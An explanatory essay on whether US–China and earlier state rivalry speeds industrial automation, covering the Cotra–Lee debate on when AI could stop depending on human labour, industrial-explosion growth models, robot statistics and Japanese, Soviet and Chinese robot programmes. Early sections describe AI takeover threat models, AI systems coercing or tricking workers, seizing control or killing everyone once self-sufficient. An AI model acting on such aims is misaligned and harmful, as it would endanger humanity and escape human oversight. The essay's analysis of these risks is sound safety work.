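# Great-power and military competition as a driver of industrial automation

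## What the claim says and why human labor matters to AI systems

Industrial automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do in factories, mines, ports and warehouses. Companies mostly automate for commercial reasons, because machines cost less than the workers they replace, work more precisely, or fill jobs for which workers are hard to find. A government that expects a war, or expects a rival to cut off its supplies, may also pay for an automated shell factory or chip plant that no private investor would build. The amount it will pay beyond the commercial return is a security premium. Economic historians and people who worry about AI safety both want to know whether rivalry between states, today above all between the United States and China, makes automation come sooner or go further than profit alone would take it.

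AI systems depend on human labor because people build and maintain the chips, buildings and electricity supply they run on. As long as that holds, an AI system that got rid of people would lose the means to keep running. Automation reduces this dependence, and if governments pay to automate because a rival is doing so, the dependence could end earlier than a forecast based on profit would suggest.

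### What AI systems need people for

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used a thought experiment in early 2026 to describe AI systems' dependence on human labor. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

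Nothing that exists today comes close. Just keeping AI systems running takes constant work, since power equipment and buildings wear out and somebody has to repair and eventually replace them. Growth takes more work. For a while, the AI systems could run more copies on the same chips by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and build places to house the chips and new power plants to run them. To keep growing, they would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

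That is only the part of the economy closest to the chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee points to logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and crawling under floors to connect it. These jobs are geographically scattered, so if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machine gets stuck.

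Nobody seems to know how many people AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed to sustain the current AI population, and she would like someone to map the whole chain, stage by stage, and track the number as it shrinks. The number matters well before it reaches zero. If AI systems need a million people, those people have considerable collective power to refuse, but if the systems need only a few thousand, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to sustain them.

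Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system that could run a power plant does not count as self-sufficient while people still run the plant. This matters a great deal for the question of rivalry because governments have much more say over whether a plant replaces its staff than over whether someone invents the software to do it.

AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but some other disasters don't require self-sufficiency. Cotra says AI systems might take control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, or might trick or force people into building what they lack. Their need for human labor is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first looks, though if that need disappeared, they would have one less reason to keep people alive.

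### How soon the dependence could end

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's favorite piece of evidence is a lunch-delivery robot. Six years before the exchange, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk robots, boxes on wheels that drive at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee can't name a missing breakthrough that explains this. He suspects a mix of mundane causes: making the robots reliable and easy to repair, paying the people who look after them, and thin margins on a delivered lunch. He sees the same pattern in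 Waymo's driverless taxis, which now work but will take years to spread because building factories and getting permits is slow.

He is more pessimistic about robots that could replace people generally. He thinks today's humanoid robots have nothing like the human hand, with its dense sense of touch, or the body's durability. A robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a worker who lasts thirty years. Even after a good prototype exists, he estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to reach the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable machines needed. Meanwhile, he expects the economical choice for most tasks to be a simpler specialized robot with a human working beside it. This pairing could automate 95 to 99% of a job and then go no further.

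Cotra locates the obstacle elsewhere. Companies already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and she thinks their poor usefulness comes more from bad brains than from bad bodies. If so, a jump in AI ability would find a stock of bodies ready to use and a production line already growing. (She also keeps open a route that skips robots altogether, in which very capable AI systems design tiny self-copying machines closer to biology. Lee thinks that could take decades.)

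The evidence so far favors Lee's view of humanoids, at least for the next few years. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, wrote in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) that humanoids in real production remain limited to demonstrators and pilot projects, and that mass adoption as universal factory helpers will not come in the near or medium term. IFR's members include makers of the conventional robots that humanoids would compete with, so its skepticism should carry slightly less weight. Its forecast also doesn't address Cotra's main point, which is about what happens once the AI controlling the robots improves.

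Human labor also matters because some knowledge has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, restarting the plants might take the rest of humanity decades. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings each machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on exactly that knowledge, because automating the specialists' work is profitable. Cotra adds that AI systems may become good enough at learning to start out doing the job badly and then work it out by trial and error.

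Cotra's forecast depends largely on automation being profitable. She expects that once AI systems can handle every step of their own production, AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could buy their way into any part of the supply chain that lagged. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that a chip plant without workers would be enormously profitable, Lee wasn't sure, because it would save some thousands of salaries but might not make chips much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and skilled people are scarce wherever governments try to bring chip production home.

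Neither forecast rests on a model or a dataset, and a sidewalk robot is only one example. Still, the two positions are more compatible than the gap between ten years and fifty suggests. Cotra's argument is strongest for chips, where demand is huge and profit margins are high. Lee's is strongest for low-cost, scattered, awkward work, where a company gains little by replacing the last person. A self-sufficient AI population would need both kinds of work done. Rivalry between states could therefore add money where there is already plenty, which might change little, or it could pay to automate the tedious work that companies have little financial reason to automate.

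### Three strengths of the claim

The most modest form of the claim is that rivalry makes automation happen sooner. For example, a port that would have installed driverless cranes for commercial reasons in 2035 installs them by 2030 because the government covers part of the cost. A stronger form is that rivalry also extends automation to tasks that companies seeking profit would leave to people for good, or at least until machines became far cheaper. The strongest form is that states trying to keep pace with a rival accept less human control, meaning people's practical ability to understand, refuse, correct or stop what an automated system does.

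Each form of the claim compares the actual world with a counterfactual one in which the rivalry never happened and companies automated only for profit. Nobody can observe that world, and what researchers need to find out about it differs from case to case.

To measure how much state money sped up automation, one has to estimate when an industry would have automated without it. One can compare an industry that got state money with a similar one that did not, or compare the same industry before and after. Either comparison can mislead if the subsidy only moves purchases forward. If factories buy in 2026 the robots they would have bought in 2028, sales jump and then fall, and by 2030 there are as many robots as there would have been without the subsidy.

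Claims that military competition extends the reach of automation need evidence that the machines would not have paid for themselves. Good evidence would be a plant that loses money without state support, or an owner who returns to human workers when the support stops. Defense gives states a reason to pay for such plants because they need surge capacity, the ability to raise output quickly in a crisis. This usually requires keeping equipment idle in peacetime, which most companies avoid.

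Loss of human control is the hardest change to attribute to rivalry, because companies also remove human supervisors to save wages, so a missing supervisor proves nothing by itself. Stronger evidence would be officials dropping a check they would otherwise have kept because a rival was moving quickly. Human control can also change independently of the amount of automation. A manager may be able to shut down a factory that has no workers, while a factory full of workers may follow instructions from software that none of them understands.

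The existence of a large state program does not show that it increased automation. Governments tend to back industries that are already growing, and their money may go to companies that would have bought the machines anyway. A program can even slow civilian automation by taking engineers and materials that civilian industry would have used, which economists call crowding out.

In China, national strategy and a labor shortage may both have driven automation. In IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits the country's success to the national robotics strategy it began ten years earlier. The same release says that demographic change has left China short of labor and that automation is the preferred remedy. Either cause could explain the number of robots in China's factories, and IFR does not try to separate them. The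 latest plan stresses technological self-reliance, yet in 2025 installations of foreign robots in China grew by 27% and those of Chinese robots by only 15%. That is hard to explain by the strategy alone and looks more like factory owners buying what suits them, although a subsidy can also pay for a foreign robot.

### Where the five largest robot users stand

IFR counts industrial robots, which are reprogrammable factory machines with several axes of movement. It publishes yearly installations, the stock in operation, and robot density (robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees). The installations below come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) and the densities from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The national stocks are a year older. The Chinese figure comes from China Daily (2025) and the Japanese one from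 IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). The other three are calculated by multiplication from the shares in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Stock in 2024 | Density in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 2,027,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | about 392,000 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 450,500 | 452 |
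| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | about 392,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | about 280,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% | 4,663,773 | 152 |

The world's stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025. China installed 295,000 of the 542,000 new robots in 2024, or 54%, and its share rose to 59% in 2025. The rest of the world installed roughly a quarter of a million robots in each year, so practically all the growth in installations in 2025 came from China.

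South Korea, rather than either of the two main rivals, has the highest robot density, meaning the most robots relative to its workforce. The United States ranks 8th and China 19th. South Korea's installations have hovered around 31,000 a year since 2019. Density mostly reflects what a country makes and how long it has been making it, so changes in density are a better guide to the present. According to IFR, density rose by 147% in China between 2020 and 2025, against about 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America. A state drive would produce a rise like China's, but so would a labor shortage or ordinary catching up from a low base.

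The density figures need some care. China's figure for 2024 was 166. The Robot Report, a trade publication, explains that it reflects new employment data from China's statistics bureau, so older estimates do not belong in the same series. South Korea's density was 1,220 in the 2024 data that IFR cited in June 2026 and 1,066 a year later. Korean factories kept installing robots at almost the same rate, so the drop seems more likely to reflect a change in counting than a real decline. IFR's figures for robot stocks are also estimates, based on data from robot suppliers and national associations. The whole series covers only factory robots, so it excludes driverless mining trucks and any machine that might one day climb Lee's telephone poles.

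IFR forecasts that robot installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. It expects trade policy, industrial policy and the wish for safer supply chains to move manufacturing into high-wage countries, where factories need more machines per worker. But it also says this may shift the regional pattern of demand. A robot that a subsidy brings to Ohio may be one that a factory in Guangdong would otherwise have bought, in which case installations would accelerate in America but not worldwide.

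## How rivalry changes the decision to automate

A company considering a robot often works out the payback period, which is the price of the machine divided by what it saves in a year. If the company wants its money back within two years and the machine would take three, it keeps its workers. The rule is crude because it ignores any savings after the payback date, but it makes the effect of government funding easy to see.

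### A robot cell with and without state money

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot cell (a robot with its tools, safety fence and controls) costs $400,000 and saves $120,000 a year, and the company insists on payback within two years. A government that fears a war offers to pay 30% of the price. It also offers $40,000 a year for surge capacity, meaning the company keeps the cell ready to switch to military orders at short notice.

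| Arrangement | Cost to the company | Yearly saving plus state payment | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state money | $400,000 | $120,000 | 3.3 years |
| Grant only | $280,000 | $120,000 | 2.3 years |
| Surge payment only | $400,000 | $160,000 | 2.5 years |
| Grant and surge payment | $280,000 | $160,000 | 1.75 years |
| No state money, five years later | $236,000 | $120,000 | 2.0 years |

The company wouldn't buy with either offer alone, but it does with both. A single grant of 40% would also have worked, since it cuts the price to two years' savings. But in return for the yearly payment, the company promises extra output, and the government can stop paying if the company breaks that promise.

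The last row assumes that robot costs fall by 10% a year. At that rate, the company would have bought the cell without government help after about five years, so the government's spending only makes the factory automate sooner. Over those five years, the government spends $320,000 on a $400,000 machine, which is a lot to pay for having it earlier. A finance ministry would probably refuse, but a defense ministry that expects to need the shells in year three might agree.

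Rivalry can also lengthen the payback period. A 25% tariff on a rival's robots would raise the price to $500,000, and the company would then need more than four years to recover that amount.

### Work that never pays commercially

Falling prices don't make every task worth automating. A machine that repairs power lines in a remote valley might cost $400,000 and save only $20,000 a year, because the crew it replaces rarely goes there. A company that requires payback within two years wouldn't buy it until the price fell to $40,000. That would take 22 years if the price fell 10% a year, and it may stop falling long before then. Lee expects people to keep doing this sort of scattered work.

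A government might pay for the machine anyway. In a war the repair crew could be in the army, and a blackout could stop a munitions plant whose output the government values far above $20,000. A grant of 90% would get the company to buy. Here the security premium changes whether the job is ever automated, since the company might never have bought the machine for profit alone. But the change may last only as long as the fear of war does. When the machine wears out, the company will hire a crew again unless the government pays for a replacement.

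The effect could outlast the fear if state orders made the machines much cheaper for everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the social consequences of very capable AI, notes that solar panels became about 20% cheaper with every doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, the repair machine's price would fall from $400,000 to $40,000 after about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in production, which is far more than a few military orders would provide.

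Military planners may also want to keep workers whom a company would replace, because an enemy can jam or hack a production line, and a line that only software can run stops when the software does. Suppose the defense ministry makes the company in the first example keep trained workers as a backup, at a cost of $40,000 a year. The annual saving drops to $80,000, and the payback period rises from 3.3 years to five. If the ministry pays those workers itself, the payback period doesn't change, but the workers still keep jobs that the company would otherwise have cut.

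### When robots can build robots

In the robot cell example, a five-year head start gives the state five years of one cell's extra output. The head start would be worth far more if robots could build robots, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each new robot would add labor that could build more robots, so physical output would keep doubling without more human workers.

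They expect this industrial explosion to come after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. Physical work takes longer to automate partly because data about it is expensive to collect. Growth would also be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies, whereas producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

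Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and the software monitors them, advises them in real time and reorganizes the factory around them. They guess that this makes workers about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive, and that another doubling comes from office workers moving into manual jobs. They put the total at roughly tenfold.

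The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Many kinds of machines in many factories make each other's parts, so the whole collection can reproduce without human labor, even though no single robot copies itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things even faster, because small things take less time to make. One estimate of the maximum speed comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

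Growth would also accelerate, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. One estimate, based on cost records in other industries, is that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles in a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after a little more than five years.

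### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

That starting point of one year rests on two rough calculations. In the first, Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast today's factories could make more factories. If a plant worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock can double in a year. This is the payback rule applied to machinery instead of money. They report that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts.

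Both amounts should be in trillions. The US economy produced around $26 trillion that year, and manufacturing is about a tenth of it. Davidson himself puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), so $5.4 billion would be far too small. The error doesn't affect the result, because $5.4 trillion divided by $2.6 trillion still gives about two years.

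They get from two years to one by assuming that superhuman AI management cuts the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labor, which they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh. Even two years may be too short, since robot factories would also need mines, power stations and roads. The same calculation for the whole world, dividing $400 trillion of capital by a little over $100 trillion of yearly output, gives nearly four years, though a robot economy could do without some of that capital.

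The second calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a share of the cost of an existing factory, and doubling the robot population would require building new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Free AI labor in design and management lowers it to about a year or less. The paper gives this method less weight than the first.

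They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note is also slightly inconsistent about the first doubling, which takes about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. His paper *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) bases this estimate on standard data on US industry. He explains in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that his method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and so include the suppliers that a figure for manufacturing alone leaves out. His result gives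 some support to the one-year figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method.

A Coefficient Giving post on how AI-driven growth would spread between countries assumes a lower rate of about 18% a year under full automation, a figure it takes from the economists Korinek and Suh. At that rate, output doubles in a little over four years. This would still be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would give a rival much more time to respond.

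### Outgrowing a rival

If the number of robots doubles every year in two rival states, the one that starts five years earlier will have 32 times as many. That lead could justify a far larger security premium than the robot cell did. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asks whether a leading country could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

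Under ordinary exponential growth, if two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But Davidson thinks that growth could get faster as the economy gets bigger after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do both the thinking and, through robots, the physical work of people. He illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant.

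Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. One country starts with an output of 100 and initially grows at 5% a year, while another starts at 50 and initially grows at 2.5%. After ten years they produce 200 and 67, after fifteen 400 and 80, and after eighteen 1,000 and 91. The equation must fail before year twenty, when the first country's output would become infinite, but by the time it fails the second country may be too far behind to matter.

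Davidson raises several objections to his own argument, one of which concerns trade. If the other countries trade with each other, they grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share to about 70% if it did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

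No country can make everything it needs, so a country that cut off trade would have to rebuild the chip supply chain from scratch. Davidson imagines its output falling to a third. He isn't very worried about this, because an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss, and a country could also separate from its rivals gradually.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously, because a country behind the frontier can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. It can also buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, at great cost to them. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. German workers, for example, would build robots in German factories with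 instructions from an American AI system, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether anyone will make that effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this overestimates how much rivals can copy. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows the secrets, so there is nobody to bribe or recruit. That seems right about research, but rivals can still buy robots and take them apart.

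Copying makes it harder for one country to get far ahead, but it doesn't obviously slow automation. If American robot designs reach German and Chinese factories quickly, robots spread widely. Preventing copying would concentrate robots in one bloc and might leave the world with fewer of them for some years.

A country might not need to outgrow everyone to dominate. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about thirty years to double their output. But size alone doesn't give that kind of lead. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, or three doublings, and British military technology is not ninety years behind. The claim is more plausible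 if a country doubles its output by inventing better machines than by building more of the same ones.

### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such a state might grow faster because it can make its people save more, so that more output goes into new factories, and because it may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

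A toy example in the paper shows how much saving could matter. Suppose automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and an authoritarian country uses 75% of its factories for this while the rest make other goods. Its stock of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. If a democracy starts with the same number of factories but uses only 50% of them to make copies, the authoritarian country has more than twice as many after ten years.

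In the early years, though, a lack of savings might not limit growth. The same paper calculates that a $100,000 humanoid doing a $50,000 job for five times the usual hours would pay for itself in less than six months. It expects such returns to attract heavy outside investment, so that growth depends on how fast companies can physically build robots. A democracy with open capital markets would then have no shortage of funds. Permits and land would matter more, which would give an advantage to a government that can overrule local objections. Savings rates would matter later, when returns had fallen and people wanted to consume more of what the robots made.

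### What the growth argument takes for granted

All of this assumes robots that can do every kind of physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models a case where physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. People keep roughly half of all income for most of the time in between. The 92-year figure depends on assumed costs and isn't a forecast. But the example shows how the intelligence explosion could arrive decades before the industrial one.

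A state could get much of the military benefit of automation while its machines still depended on people. If making a robot took one twentieth of the human labor it takes now, the same workforce could make twenty times as many. With 99% automation, the upper end of Lee's range, it could make a hundred times as many before the shortage of people stopped further growth. A hundredfold increase in arms production might well decide a war, so automating the last 1% would add less to the state's security than automating the first 99%.

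A robot that pays for itself in six months doesn't need a subsidy, because a company that requires payback within two years would buy it even at four times the price. State money therefore matters most before robots become that good, when it can fund research and machines that lose money. After that, rivalry would speed up automation mainly by discouraging governments from limits they might otherwise impose to protect jobs or land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slow permitting would leave a country much weaker militarily as well as economically, and that a country which waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry. Formal models of technology races apply similar reasoning to safety precautions.

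States would also have to believe in the payoff before they could see it. A government that gives the industrial explosion a one-in-ten chance should spend about a tenth as much as one that is convinced it will happen. Rising robot sales won't prove that it is coming, because companies can buy more robots every year while people still do essential work in making them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates ordinary market growth from autonomous reproduction for this reason. It also calculates that the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% a year to match the human population by 2050, which is slower than Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling.

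A better signal would be the share of spending on a product that goes to machines and other capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes following this share in particular industries. If it approached 100% for robots and everything that goes into them, making more robots would require almost no human labor. A state that waited for that evidence would start late. If robots really doubled annually, each year of delay would put it behind by another factor of two, though it could make up some of the gap by copying.

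Governments might get an earlier signal from the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages. If AI direction raised the output of ordinary factories several times over, officials who had dismissed the idea would have a reason to reconsider. But that stage depends on human workers, and a state trying to outproduce a rival would want as many of them as it could find.

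## Earlier state automation drives in Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Governments were promoting factory robots decades before anyone forecast an industrial explosion. Japan, the Soviet Union and China each ran a large program while robots were expensive and could do only a few jobs, which is when state money should matter most. Japan, and later China, had more robots than any other country, while Soviet factories mostly got simple machines that Western engineers would not usually have called robots. But Japanese companies and many Chinese ones had strong reasons to buy robots even without state help.

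### Japan's robot boom began before the subsidies

Kawasaki Heavy Industries started building robots in the late 1960s under license from Unimation, an American company. Kawasaki Robotics, its robot business, says the first model cost 12 million yen, when university graduates started on 30,000 yen a month. Car makers were the first to buy it. Kawasaki Robotics claims that one machine did the work of ten experienced welders on each of the day and night shifts, replacing twenty people. The manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate, but at 1970 labor costs the robot only had to replace six workers to pay for itself in two years.

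Rising wages then made robots worthwhile for many more companies. The figures below come from GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a set of case studies of Japan by the US Congress's audit office. A playback robot repeats movements stored in its memory.

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly labor cost per worker (million yen) | 0.99 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Average robot price (million yen) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
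| Average price in years of labor cost | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Playback robot price (million yen) | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Playback price in years of labor cost | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Robot prices hardly changed, but labor costs tripled. Ignoring running costs, an average robot that replaced one worker would have taken more than four years to pay for itself in 1970 and less than two by 1975. Japanese robot production began to rise rapidly in 1976.

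The Japanese government had done very little for robots by then. A 1971 law made robot makers eligible for tax and financial help. The trade ministry, MITI, began a project to develop an unmanned factory but abandoned it within a few years as too ambitious. Japan's best-known robot policies mostly date from 1980.

MITI officials and industry representatives told GAO that Japan's most important measure for promoting robots was the Japan Robot Leasing Company, or JAROL, which opened in April 1980. Robot makers and insurance companies owned it, and the state-run Japan Development Bank supplied about 60% of its operating funds in low-interest loans. JAROL paid the manufacturer in full and leased the robot to a factory for about five years, so a small company could get a robot without having the money to buy one. In its first full year it signed 52 leases worth 1.14 billion yen, more than twice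 what it expected. About 90% of its leases went to small and medium-sized companies, which private leasing companies often turned away.

Japanese robot shipments were worth 78.4 billion yen in 1980, and JAROL's leases amounted to about 1.5% of that. The government also budgeted 5.8 billion yen that year for loans to smaller companies that wanted robots for dirty or dangerous work. Even if the companies had borrowed all of it, the loans and leases together would have covered only about 9% of shipments.

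A tax break reached more buyers but was worth little to each. From 1980, companies could deduct an extra 13% of the price of a computerized robot from their taxable income in the first year. This only postponed the tax, because they had less left to deduct later. For example, a company taxed at 50% that bought a robot for 10 million yen would postpone 650,000 yen of tax. If it could borrow at 8%, a five-year delay would save it about 200,000 yen in interest, or 2% of the robot's price. The rise in wages during the 1970s had a far larger effect on the payback period.

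Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry put limited money into automation research. It spent about 13 billion yen over several years on automated production of small batches of metal parts. It also planned a seven-year, 30-billion-yen program for advanced robots to start in April 1982, but postponed it because of budget constraints. One industry analyst told Congress that private companies supplied the overwhelming share of robot research money.

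MITI's defenders have a better case on small companies. Ministry officials argued that these companies suffered most from the labor shortage and could least afford a robot. Some industry representatives agreed that the help was useful, but conceded that the robot industry would have kept growing without it. *Three‐year payback makes installing robots all worthwhile* (Hartley, 1981) describes a small company that, within three years, recovered an investment that included 11 robots, so at least some small buyers had good commercial reasons to automate. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studied Japan from 1978 to 2017 and found that falling robot prices increased both the number of robots and employment in the industries that used them. A large enough subsidy could therefore have sped up adoption, but Japan's was small.

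The ministry's support for chip research may have improved Japanese robots more than any robot policy did, though GAO doesn't try to measure this. Modern robots depend on microprocessors, and in the late 1970s the government lent Japanese computer companies nearly 30 billion yen for joint research on advanced chips.

Overall, the evidence favors the companies. The main programs began after the boom started in 1976, so they can't have caused it. GAO was writing only two years after the programs began, however, so it couldn't judge their later effects.

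### Soviet factories and the plan

The Soviet Union began its robot program in the mid-1970s and relied on production targets. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), Soviet factories made 14,000 robots in 1984, and the government planned to have 120,000 at work in the machine-building industries by 1990. Most Soviet robots were closer to simple manipulators, which move a part or tool through a few preset motions. Western robots could be reprogrammed for other jobs, and some could use cameras to guide their movements.

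The Soviet count of flexible manufacturing systems was also too high. In such a system, one computer runs several machine tools and robots, so a factory can switch between products without rebuilding the line. Soviet officials claimed 60 of them in 1984. In 1987, the CIA put the number of full systems at 35 or more and said the Soviet total had included simpler cells and semiautomated lines without the necessary computers. The 1986–90 plan called for 1,800 systems, again using the looser definition, and 30,000 smaller units.

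Another CIA assessment reports a Soviet claim that at least 80% of manufacturing processes in the vehicle industry were "automated or mechanized" by 1983. The percentage doesn't show how much human work remained, because the category covers everything from a robot to a powered hoist. The industry did get modern equipment, including about $1.6 billion worth in identified orders from the West between 1976 and 1985.

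Soviet managers had good reasons to produce robots but little reason to make them useful. Ministries told each enterprise how many units to make, usually by adding to the previous year's output, and paid bonuses for meeting monthly quotas. The easiest way for a robot factory to meet its quota was to make large numbers of a simple model. Customers generally had to accept the robots they were given. Manufacturers felt no responsibility for how a machine performed after it left the factory, so repair and support were poor.

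The factories receiving the robots had quotas too. A manager who stopped a production line to install a robot risked missing the monthly target, and if the robot raised output, the ministry might demand more next year. Managers also preferred long runs of the same product, which defeated much of the purpose of a system designed to switch between products. A plan could therefore get robots installed without giving anyone a reason to run them. Neither the production figure nor the number installed would show how many robots stood idle.

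These estimates come from an adversary's intelligence service, but Soviet leaders had reached a similar view. CIA analysts note that Mikhail Gorbachev and other officials recognized the need for more initiative in factories and closer links between suppliers and customers. By 1987 the government was testing reforms that would make enterprises finance more of their own spending and give them more freedom to trade.

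It is hard to say how much automation profit alone would have produced, because the Soviet Union had no private manufacturers for comparison. If managers had been spending their own enterprise's money and could have refused a bad machine, they would probably have bought fewer robots, at least of the kind on offer.

### China before and after Made in China 2025

China's government also set targets, but most robot buyers were companies seeking profit. In 2013 its industry ministry issued guidance on developing the robot industry. Made in China 2025, a national plan published in 2015 to move manufacturing toward more advanced products, included robots among its ten priority industries. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports that the plan aimed for 100,000 robots a year and 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, three times the density of 2015. A robot plan for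 2016–2020 set the same output goal for robots made with domestic technology and promoted robots outside factories.

Cities supplied much of the money. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, began paying companies in 2014 to replace workers with robots. By the end of 2015, 1,262 companies had applied. Their projects were worth more than 10 billion yuan and removed 71,000 jobs, which is at least 140,000 yuan per job. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate of $3.30 an hour for Chinese manufacturing labor in 2015, or around 50,000 yuan for a year of 2,400 hours. At that rate, the projects would have paid for themselves in roughly three years without a subsidy. City officials, who were defending their own policy, said that three quarters of the companies kept as many workers as before or hired more. This could be true if those companies were expanding.

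As in Japan, China's robot boom started before the state's main automation plan. The country bought 15,000 robots in 2010 and 57,000 in 2014. Manufacturing wages rose by almost 10% a year after inflation between 2005 and 2016, and the working-age population began to shrink in 2015.

Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong and Hubei about their operations in 2015. Only 8.6% (about 96) used robots, and 15% of those (about 14) had received a subsidy for them. Companies with higher wages or more workers quitting were more likely to use robots. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) in either was associated with a chance of using robots about three percentage points higher. State-owned companies were, if anything, less likely to use them.

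These are correlations from a single year, so they can't establish why a company bought a robot. Companies with high wages might differ from low-wage ones in many other ways. The survey also covers only the first year of Made in China 2025. Still, 85% of robot users hadn't received a subsidy, so subsidies probably don't explain most of the early growth.

### What the Chinese subsidies achieved

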